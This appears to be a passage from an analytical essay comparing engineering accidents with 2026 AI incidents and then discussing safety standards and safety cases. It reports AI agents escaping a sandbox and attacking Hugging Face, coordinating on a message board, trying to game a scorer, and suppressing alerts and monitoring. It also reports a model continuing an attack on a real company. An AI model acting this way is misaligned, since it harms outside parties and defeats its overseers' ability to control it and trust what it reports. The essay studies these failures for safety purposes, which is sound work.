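If a break-in does 100 times as much harm as a pause, a 1% chance of a break-in is enough to justify pausing. A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and a real missile could kill them if they waited. OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, and a pause would mostly have delayed its work.

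The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then responders had proof that agents had taken over an internal service. They blocked the routes they knew about, but the agents found another within about a day. The research model had also trained while the message board existed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment when their proper tools did not work. Rebuilding the service could not remove behaviour the model had learned in training.

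An internal team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The team's observation apparently never reached the people who could have used it. The Mars navigators' doubts similarly went no further than e-mails.

Almost everything public about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research wrote the main outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings of May and June. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@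 Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report contains little reflection on decision making and safety culture. That seems fair, since OpenAI states in the report that staff let the run continue but does not explain why.

### How the two cases differ

Anthropic wrongly assumed that a barrier existed. Trying to reach an outside website before the tests began could have revealed the open connection, and Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that it and Irregular should have taken. This check would not have been enough for OpenAI, because its sandbox did block direct access and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI needed people who would act when they saw the barrier failing.

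Nobody at Anthropic had closely read the records that contained the evidence, while people at OpenAI read the alerts and discounted them. Anthropic stopped its tests on the first day of its review, but it already knew what had happened at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's staff could not have known in June.

Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. This was too generous, since Opus 4.7 had kept attacking a company after recognising it as real. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic as also acknowledging, by the end of August, two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

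### A component that pursues a goal

The software in the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 did not look for a way around anything. It did the same thing whenever the same conditions occurred. An agent that meets an obstacle tries something else, so a weakness that would almost never cause trouble by chance can become likely to do so. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 gets past a barrier. If random faults test the barrier ten times a year, one will get past it about once in 1,000 years. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board. If each of them made ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

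1 − 0.9999¹²'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

The agent could then tell the others how it had done it. Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when holes in successive defenses briefly line up, does not fit this well because the agents were searching for the holes.

Agents seem more likely to reach real systems when they cannot solve their assigned tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Anthropic's January incident also began with an impossible task, in a test that had no working way to give up. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried eight times to leave the exercise, failed, and then looked for other ways to finish it.

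The agents' attack on Hugging Face also rested on a false assumption. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept their answers as legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether answers were legitimate, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The two organizations also found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, which many press accounts described as the target of the attack.

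Leveson's model can describe part of these incidents. An agent is a controller with a process model, and that model can be wrong, as Mars Polar Lander's was. Her method is harder to use before an accident, because analysts have to list a controller's unsafe actions, and an agent may take one they did not list.

Agents in the same situation behaved differently. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and declined to take part. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems, but continued after an agent with no authority to approve anything posted "GO".

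### Is "accident" the right word?

Both cases are accidents in Leveson's sense, even if somebody could have foreseen them. Neither company wanted its agents to attack anyone, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He calls the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 known incidents and "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) attributes the number to the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims, and it is unclear how serious the other incidents were. OpenAI replied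 that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

If Bonta is right, the attack was still an accident, like a crash caused by a drunk driver, because an accident can result from negligence as long as nobody planned it. Intent matters more in criminal law. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that a hacking offence requires someone to knowingly hack a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

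The agents chose a target and worked on it for days, and some wrote that they were probably not allowed to, so "attack" describes their actions better than "accident". "Accident" is the better word for how two companies came to let it happen. Calling the whole event an attack by rogue AI would draw attention away from the unchecked connection and the alert of 27 June.

### Changes since July

Anthropic resumed its tests at the end of August. It now has a system that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment or reach the internet and alerts the people in charge. Outside testers must use sandboxes without internet access and check whether the tasks are possible. They must also have the model look for flaws in the sandbox under close supervision before the test, and monitor the runs continuously. These rules address the causes of all four incidents.

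According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic also hired METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

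OpenAI's most relevant change requires responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule might have stopped it, but only if the monitoring system had rated the alert among the most severe.

OpenAI also monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models during tests, which it did not do for the ExploitGym runs. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is limited evidence that the monitor would catch another incident, because OpenAI had improved it with knowledge of this one, and the next may look different. The monitor may not be an independent safeguard either. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and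 switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups will study how models behave and whether safeguards detect misbehaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI's descriptions of the groups' work do not mention the decisions that its staff made between May and July.

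## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares ten accidents and incidents, from the Therac-25 overdoses to the escape of OpenAI's test agents. The last column involves some judgement, since someone can always think of one more safeguard.

| Case | Part that broke its own specification | Assumption that proved false | What the people nearest did | Earlier warning | Missing independent safeguard |
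|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Control software | Testing had removed the software's errors | Operators pressed P to resume, as they often did | Yes, from June 1985 | A circuit to cut the beam whatever the software did |
| Ariane 5 | None | One value would stay as small as on Ariane 4 | Nobody could act in time | None known | A backup that could survive the same software error |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Ground software | The thruster file was in newton-seconds | Navigators discussed odd figures by e-mail | Yes, for five months | A check against the spacecraft's own figures |
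| Patriot, Tornado | The aircraft's IFF equipment | A track that fitted the criteria and gave no answer was a missile | The crew fired, as the Army had trained them to | Yes, from 1991 | A second way to identify friendly aircraft |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | None known | "Ready" would only prepare the launchers | The director gave the order | Yes, from 1991 | A separate confirmation before an automatic launch |
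| 737 MAX | Angle-of-attack sensor | Pilots would counter a fault in about four seconds | Both crews trimmed against MCAS | Yes, in a simulator and on an earlier flight | A comparison with the second sensor |
| Uber | The operator, who broke the phone rule | An operator would be watching the road | The operator looked away | Yes, 18 operators had broken the phone rule | The Volvo's own emergency braking |
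| Waymo, autumn 2025 | None known | A car waiting for a school bus was in its way | Nobody was in the driver's seat | Not before the first event | A separate check that kept the car stopped |
| Anthropic | The test network, if anyone had specified isolation | The network was offline | Nobody read the records closely | Only in unread records | A block on outside connections |
| OpenAI | The sandbox | Agents could not reach the internet | Staff let the run continue | Yes, from late May | An automatic stop beyond the agents' reach |

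### Patterns and exceptions

Equipment or software clearly failed to meet its specification in five of the ten rows. Only Ariane 5, the F/A-18 and probably Waymo look like pure interaction accidents, in which every part works as designed. But a broken part often explains how the trouble started better than it explains the harm. The false sensor reading on the 737 MAX could also have set off confusing warnings on an older 737, but that plane had no MCAS to push the nose down.

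Often, a suitable safeguard already existed but was not in use. AECL left out circuits that had protected patients on the Therac-20, nobody loaded the Patriot battery's Mode 1 codes, Boeing connected MCAS to only one of the two available sensors, and Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Mars Climate Orbiter was sending correct figures that its navigators did not know about. Operators of automated systems could start by listing the protections they have removed, disabled or never connected, which is easier than imagining new ones. This would not have helped in every case. Ariane 5's backup was running but also failed, and nothing suggests that Waymo or the two AI companies had a suitable safeguard that they were not using.

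Most of the people closest to each event followed their training or their usual routine. Uber's operator is the clearest exception, and the Patriot director is a disputed one.

Seven rows contain a clear warning, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table has no rows for projects that had warnings and no accident. Suppose that 1% of projects end in an accident, that 90% of those had a warning, and that 50% of the safe projects had one too. The chance that a project with a warning ends in an accident is then

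0.009 / (0.009 + 0.495) ≈ 1.8%,

so the warning has not even doubled the risk. A specific warning is worth much more. Vague complaints about software are common everywhere, but a report that a machine has burned a patient while displaying "no dose" should be very rare on a safe machine.

The cases differ most in how long people had to act. Nobody could have saved Ariane 5 after lift-off. The 737 MAX pilots and the operator of Uber's car had seconds, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. AECL, the Mars navigators and OpenAI had weeks or months. Better reporting and a clear rule about when to stop could have prevented harm in the slow cases, but in the fast ones the protection had to be built into the design.

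### Larger samples

Famous accidents are a biased sample, because writers choose them for being dramatic, well documented and instructive. The reports on them also vary in quality. Leveson found that several spacecraft accident reports blamed the software without investigating how it was developed.

*Out of control* (2003), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses less famous incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* groups the primary causes of 34 control-system incidents by phase.

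| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

About two-thirds of the incidents therefore had their main cause in place before the system started operating. This fits Ariane 5, the 737 MAX and the way Uber's software handled pedestrians, while Waymo's update was a change after commissioning. But even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share with specification as the main cause could be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. The choice of one primary cause per incident also depends, again, on where the investigator stops. HSE has not changed the analysis since 1995, so it predates every case in the comparison except the Therac-25.

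Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo. In about half of them (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the software had the required function but carried it out incorrectly. Lutz traced most of these to people who had misunderstood the requirements or never identified them. Interface errors came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team. The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter fits this pattern well. However, engineers found all 209 errors during testing, and the errors that survive testing and destroy spacecraft might be of a different kind.

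*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by NASA's Lorraine Prokop, covers errors that did survive. Its 55 incidents date from 1962 to 2023, and 90% are from aerospace. In 85% of them the software produced wrong output, and in only 15% did it stop or lag badly. This matters for backups because a simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped responding but not one that is still producing wrong numbers. Restarting would have helped in only 4 of the 55 incidents. Ordinary programming mistakes, such as race conditions, account for ten. In 40%, the team judged that additional code could have prevented the problem, usually by handling an unanticipated situation.

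The sample includes the Therac-25, Ariane 5, Mars Climate Orbiter and the 737 MAX, so it is not an independent check on those cases. The team included every incident it could document, which favours large losses, and many of its judgements rely on hindsight. None of these samples counts the systems that had the same weaknesses and never failed, so they cannot show how much a weakness raises the risk.

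The share of failures attributed to "human error" depends heavily on which events people count. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* describes 1,580 anomaly reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions between 1977 and 1991, and 38% of them were human errors. Holden found that investigators attributed 96% of American aviation accidents largely to the crew. This gap probably does not mean that spacecraft controllers were that much more careful than pilots, because one sample consists of anomalies and the other of accidents, and their definitions of a human cause differ.

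*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and found some malicious intent in eight, or about 9%. The AI itself could seem malicious in only two of those: a video-game program that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and a set of Wikipedia bots that kept reversing each other's edits. This supports treating most AI incidents as accidents, at least those that someone noticed and submitted. The review predates agents that can spend days breaking into a network, so it provides little evidence of how often they will cause harm.

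### Macrae's five kinds of risk

These studies sort causes by phase or by type of error, which leaves little room for a company's habits or what its staff know. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 reports and documents on the Uber crash and derived five kinds of *sociotechnical* risk, meaning risk that arises from people and organisations together with their machines:

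- *Structural* risk comes from how the parts depend on each other. Uber's classification errors, for example, spoiled the path prediction that braking depended on.
- *Organisational* risk comes from weak supervision and management, as when Uber removed the second operator.
- *Technological* risk comes from the limits of the equipment, including limits that designers impose for other reasons, such as a smoother ride.
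- *Epistemic* risk comes from gaps in what people know. Several near misses reportedly waited days for a review, and a manager warned that Uber had more cars than its staff could learn from.
- *Cultural* risk comes from shared values and habits, such as treating miles driven as the measure of progress.

The evidence for the last two kinds is weaker because it comes largely from press reports. According to one, Uber set a target in November 2017 of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and removed emergency braking a few days later. If this is right, passenger comfort, as well as the danger of false alarms, influenced the decision.

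Macrae built the framework from the Uber case, so that case cannot be used to test it, and the Waymo and OpenAI cases are fairer tests. Waymo's update created a structural risk by changing how an older feature behaved. The Waymo case also fits what Macrae calls "learning lag", in which a company operates faster than it can learn from surprises, because Austin's cameras kept recording violations while Waymo was still preparing and installing its fix. But almost nothing is public about Waymo's culture, and the framework cannot be used to judge whether a culture is healthy if nobody has investigated it.

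In OpenAI's case, the internal service that its agents shared was a structural risk, and the leaders' ignorance of the message board was an epistemic one. Macrae's technological category fits less well, because most of its patterns describe automation that is immature, restricted or unable to recognise a hazard, whereas OpenAI's agents did harm by being resourceful. Macrae calls the framework provisional, and it would need another pattern to cover this kind of harm.

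The five kinds are broad enough that a thorough investigation of almost any accident could find an example of each, so a good fit is only weak evidence for the theory. They are more useful as questions for investigators to ask. For example, an investigator who has nothing to write under "epistemic" should probably go back and ask who knew what.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, however well people ran them. Part of his argument, as Williams and Yampolskiy summarise it, is that an organisation must trade off central control, which keeps everyone's actions consistent, against local freedom, which lets operators react quickly.

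In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage both central control and local decision-making. On nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, people did dangerous work under time pressure with remarkably few disasters. *Organizing for Reliability* quotes a recollection that the best of these groups were "nearly error free". The researchers called them *high reliability organisations*. Such organisations put safety first, train constantly, often in simulations, keep backups, treat small errors as signs of larger problems, and let the person who knows most make the decision in an emergency. The researchers argued, against Perrow, that an organisation can centralise its goals and culture while leaving decisions to the people on the spot.

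In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of dangerous close calls in the records and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better, although the fact that the United States had never had an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the high reliability view. But both sides can claim a close call, either as proof that disaster was near or that the organisation could recover.

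*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) rejects parts of both theories, criticising their narrow definitions, unclear concepts and confusion of reliability with safety. It adds that the high reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. For example, air traffic control has a good record, but its designers kept the sectors of the sky loosely coupled, so that record does not refute a theory about tightly coupled systems.

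Engineers can also respond to Perrow that a dangerous technology need not stay dangerous. High-pressure steam engines caused frequent accidents in the early nineteenth century, until science and engineering advanced enough to make them safer.

Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy describe, think the two schools neglected how organisations change over time. An organisation may start with good habits, then drift from its procedures as years without an accident make shortcuts seem safe. High reliability research describes the early period, and Perrow's theory describes what happens when an emergency suddenly requires the old discipline. This explanation is plausible, but it makes high reliability theory hard to refute, because its supporters can say after any accident that the organisation was no longer highly reliable.

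"Inevitable" is also a weak claim without a rate. If a system has a constant chance *p* of an accident each year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵗ*,

which approaches certainty for any *p* above zero. With *p* at 1 in 50, it reaches 45% in 30 years. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, it is 0.3%. Both accidents are inevitable in the long run, but only one of the systems is likely to have an accident before its owners retire it. Engineers and managers can change *p*, and the safeguards that lay unused in half of the ten cases suggest that they often could have done so cheaply.

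### Which accidents could people have foreseen?

Foreseeing a hazard is easier than foreseeing the mechanism that will produce it. AECL's analysts included "Computer selects wrong energy" in their 1983 fault tree but gave it far too low a probability. Few people could have predicted the exact keystrokes that would cause the error, but AECL didn't need to know them to fit a hardware cut-off.

Similarly, analysts had identified Mars Polar Lander's false landing signal as a possible failure before the spacecraft reached Mars, but Lockheed Martin's account of the software's design and testing removed any concern about it, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

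Methods that engineers already had would probably also have revealed the failure mechanisms in Ariane 5 (a ground test with the planned flight path) and Mars Climate Orbiter (an end-to-end test of the thruster file). Prokop classifies both losses, and the Therac-25 accidents, as reasonably knowable in advance.

She puts the 737 MAX among the 16% of incidents that a project team could not reasonably have anticipated, though she calls this category highly subjective. The classification is hard to accept because Boeing's own test pilot reacted slowly, an employee raised concerns in 2016, and Boeing already had the simulators to test a faulty sensor together with its warnings.

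The Patriot and Uber accidents were even easier to foresee. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about its use of automation, and Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. Anthropic could have discovered its open connection in a minute. OpenAI's staff could hardly have known which flaw their agents would find, but it was obvious that an agent trained to break into computers might try the ones around it.

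Waymo's first violations are the hardest to call foreseeable. Engineers could have simulated stopped school buses before every release, but they would have caught this fault only by including the rare situations in which the car calculated that it was blocking the bus. On 22 September 2025, Waymo's own monitoring found a car making this error, so the company no longer had to predict the problem.

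## What conformity with a safety standard shows

To foresee hazards, engineers usually follow a safety standard, a document in which experts from industry and government set out how to identify hazards, how much care each one requires and what records to keep. *Conformity* is the documented finding that a product or process meets a standard or regulation. Customers, regulators and courts often treat it as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on what the standard covers, and most standards cover less than people assume.

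### IEC 61508 and its integrity levels

IEC 61508 applies to safety-related electronic systems in any industry. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the template for many other standards, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62279 for railways.

The standard deals with *safety functions*, such as opening a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers work out how much each function has to reduce the risk and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates.

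| Level | Function needed only occasionally: chance of failing when needed | Function in constant use: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

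Suppose a tank without a relief valve would burst once in 10 years, and its owner will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The valve must then fail no more than once in every 500 times it has to open, which puts it in SIL 2.

These bands work well for hardware, because engineers have data on how often valves and chips wear out. Software does not wear out, so for each level the standard recommends development methods, such as coding rules, reviews and kinds of test. A company that describes a program as SIL 3 means that the developers used the methods for SIL 3, not that anyone has measured the program's failure rate and found it in the SIL 3 band.

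### One hazard rated under ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4, depending on how often cars are in that situation. *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3, with higher ratings when the harm would be harder for people to avoid.

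Take a fault that makes the power steering turn the wheels by itself at 70 mph on a motorway:

- Severity is S3, since a crash at that speed could easily kill.
- Exposure is E4, the score for situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability is C3, if fewer than 90% of drivers could keep the car in its lane.

The standard has a table that converts the scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. If none of the scores is zero, adding them gives the same result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The steering fault scores

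3 + 4 + 3 = 10,

so it gets ASIL D, the strictest level. The team must use the most demanding development methods and keep dangerous random hardware failures below about one in 100 million hours.

Now suppose the team limits the motor's force so that 95% of drivers could hold the car straight. Controllability improves to C2, and the rating drops to ASIL C. This is how the standard is supposed to work. But the rating would drop just as far if the team left the motor unchanged and made a more optimistic assumption about drivers, much as Boeing did about pilots. Jenihhin and colleagues note that engineers have some freedom to argue for a less critical classification.

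Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, object that ISO 26262 does not explicitly describe the role of the human user. This is a little harsh, since the standard's controllability score is a judgement about people. But a single score can't represent a driver who has lost track of what the car is doing. They cite research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Up to a third of drivers in that research had at some point forgotten whether it was on.

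### DO-178C and aircraft software

DO-178C, which the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Developers of level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, and someone independent must do the checking for 30 of them. Level D has 26 objectives, and level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has none.

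Most objectives concern requirements, reviews and tests. Developers must be able to trace every line of level A code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has selected it, the tests have to show that the ground signal and the pilot's selection each affect the result. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests can be enough.

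Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. DO-178C sets objectives for developing and verifying software instead of converting this limit into a software failure rate.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it barely applies to Uber's test car, whose software was not designed to assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, was written for such cases. It covers harm from the limits of a design that is working as intended, and from foreseeable misuse. Engineers classify driving situations as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. They change the design to address the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and test driving. Because they can't count the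 situations they haven't found, someone has to judge when to stop searching.

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600 (2020), a standard for self-driving vehicles. It requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company chooses its own tests and pass marks but must justify them, and its argument must address the standard's long lists of hazards and pitfalls.

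Waymo, for example, might claim that a car stays stopped while a school bus loads children. To support this, it would argue separately that the car recognises the bus, recognises its signals and remains stopped. The evidence might include simulations and recorded encounters. A good assessor would then ask which other functions could make a stopped car move, which might have led them to the feature for making way for priority vehicles.

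ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning in road vehicles. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so the training data serve as part of the specification. The document therefore covers how developers choose and check data, how they find the conditions in which a model makes mistakes, and how they monitor the model after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

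### How much testing would be enough

These standards rely heavily on methods and arguments because showing a very low failure rate by testing the finished product alone requires so much exposure. By the *rule of three*, the calculation used for quiet school weeks in Austin, a tester who has seen no failures needs an exposure of about 3/*r* to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*.

Showing by testing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that nobody could establish such low failure rates for software by testing. Running several copies of the program in parallel simulations saves calendar time, but a simulation only provides evidence about the conditions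 included in it.

Road deaths are more common, so testing is less impractical. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive for us to be 95% confident that its death rate is lower.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 250 million |
| 1 | about 395 million |
| 2 | about 525 million |
| 3 | about 645 million |

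At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would cover 250 million miles in about two and a half years. That distance would only be enough to show that the fleet is no worse than the average driver, and the average includes drunk drivers. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, a fleet would have to drive twice as far to show that it matches them. More precise comparisons require even more driving, and Jenihhin and colleagues cite calculations that call for billions of miles.

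The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo's faulty release of 2025 was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles could only have ruled out a rate above one death in 6 million miles, about 14 times the American average. A company can estimate its rates of injuries and minor crashes much sooner, but if it updates its software every few weeks, it will rarely have enough miles on any one version to show much about deaths.

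### What a certificate leaves out

Since testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, evidence of conformity is mostly about how the software was developed. A certificate for level A software shows that people reviewed it, traced it to its requirements and tested it thoroughly. We can reasonably expect such software to have fewer faults, but nobody knows how many fewer, and two teams that meet the same objectives can easily produce programs of different quality.

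Software developed to a standard also inherits any error in its requirements. The software that shut down Mars Polar Lander's engines did what its specification required, and a stricter development process might only have produced the same behaviour with better records. DO-178C requires developers to report doubtful requirements, and tracing code back to its purpose sometimes exposes a bad one, but both depend on someone noticing the problem. In the HSE's sample of control-system incidents, the primary cause was most often in the specification.

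Approval usually covers one item at a time, because a supplier can only certify what it supplies. An emergency brake and an automated driving system might each pass but still interfere with each other's radar. Uber feared this when it switched off the Volvo's emergency brake. Someone therefore has to examine the combination too. On the 737 MAX, the approval process didn't cover how an unchanged sensor affected a new function.

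Standards also lag behind new designs. Jenihhin and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that existing standards did not cover many newer uses, such as drones. They added that companies can influence standards to promote their own products. This may be hard to avoid, since most of the people who understand a new technology work for the companies that sell it, but it is a reason to be careful about treating a standard as a neutral measure of safety.

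A certificate applies only to the version of the system that was assessed. The operator of a driverless fleet can change its software overnight, while an airline needs another approval before it can load new flight-control software.

### The case for standards

The best argument for standards is the record of commercial aviation. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, observed in 2011 that no fatal airliner accident had been blamed on faulty software developed under the aviation guidelines, though there had been some alarming incidents. In 2008 an Airbus A330 flying off Western Australia pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people, because its flight-control software mishandled false sensor readings. Rushby thought that the approach evidently worked but that nobody fully understood why.

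The 737 MAX crashes do little to change this record, because MCAS did what its requirements specified. The record therefore cannot prove that a system is safe, since software can meet its requirements and still contribute to fatal crashes.

If airliners fly roughly 50 million hours a year, 20 years without a fatal software fault gives a billion hours. By the rule of three, this supports a rate below about 3 fatal faults per billion hours for the world's airline software taken together. No test programme could come close to that many hours. This is good evidence about the whole system of airline safety, which also includes backup systems, trained pilots and independent accident investigation. It is hard to tell how much DO-178C contributed, and a carmaker that adopted its 71 objectives would not acquire the other safeguards.

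Standards also preserve lessons from past accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) quotes an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". A new company that follows a standard can learn that it needs an independent check without first causing a death. Uber's test unit had no safety division or formal safety plan in 2018, and even a mediocre standard, honestly applied, would have required it to write a plan. Conformity is therefore more useful as a minimum requirement than as proof of safety, and its absence is a bad sign, at least when a suitable standard exists.

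### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case seems to avoid several of these problems. The company must argue that its particular system is safe in the setting where it operates, so a list of completed tasks is not enough. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft from the 1960s. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot air pipe after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the safety case about two years earlier. Its engineers had considered a fire in that part of the aircraft but wrongly judged it improbable.

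Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a properly prepared safety case would probably have prevented the accident. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to its customer. The Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not catch the errors. Everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so the work became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the aircraft, and the name "risk case" to discourage writers from assuming from the start that the aircraft is safe.

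Leveson similarly objected in 2011 that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, and that hazard analysis works better when they try to show that it is unsafe. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and two colleagues examined three real safety cases and found faulty reasoning in all of them. The sample was small, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. But researchers have produced very little evidence that systems with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar systems without them. A fair comparison would be difficult, since industries usually adopt safety cases together with other reforms, often after a disaster.

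The Nimrod safety case shows that a safety case needs a reviewer who is competent, independent and willing to reject it. It is not decisive evidence against the method, because a careless team could have filled in a checklist just as badly. The method's value depends on having such a reviewer and on setting out the argument clearly enough for that reviewer to challenge it.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

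New international rules depend heavily on this method. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted requirements for automated driving systems. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and submit a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must monitor and report on performance after release, and that vehicles must record safety-relevant data.

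According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This is sensible, because a fixed set of tests can establish little about a car that may encounter anything on the road. But it also means the outcome will depend on how well approval authorities assess safety cases. They will have to decide what "competent and careful" means in numbers, and a manufacturer's engineers will usually know the system far better than the authorities do.

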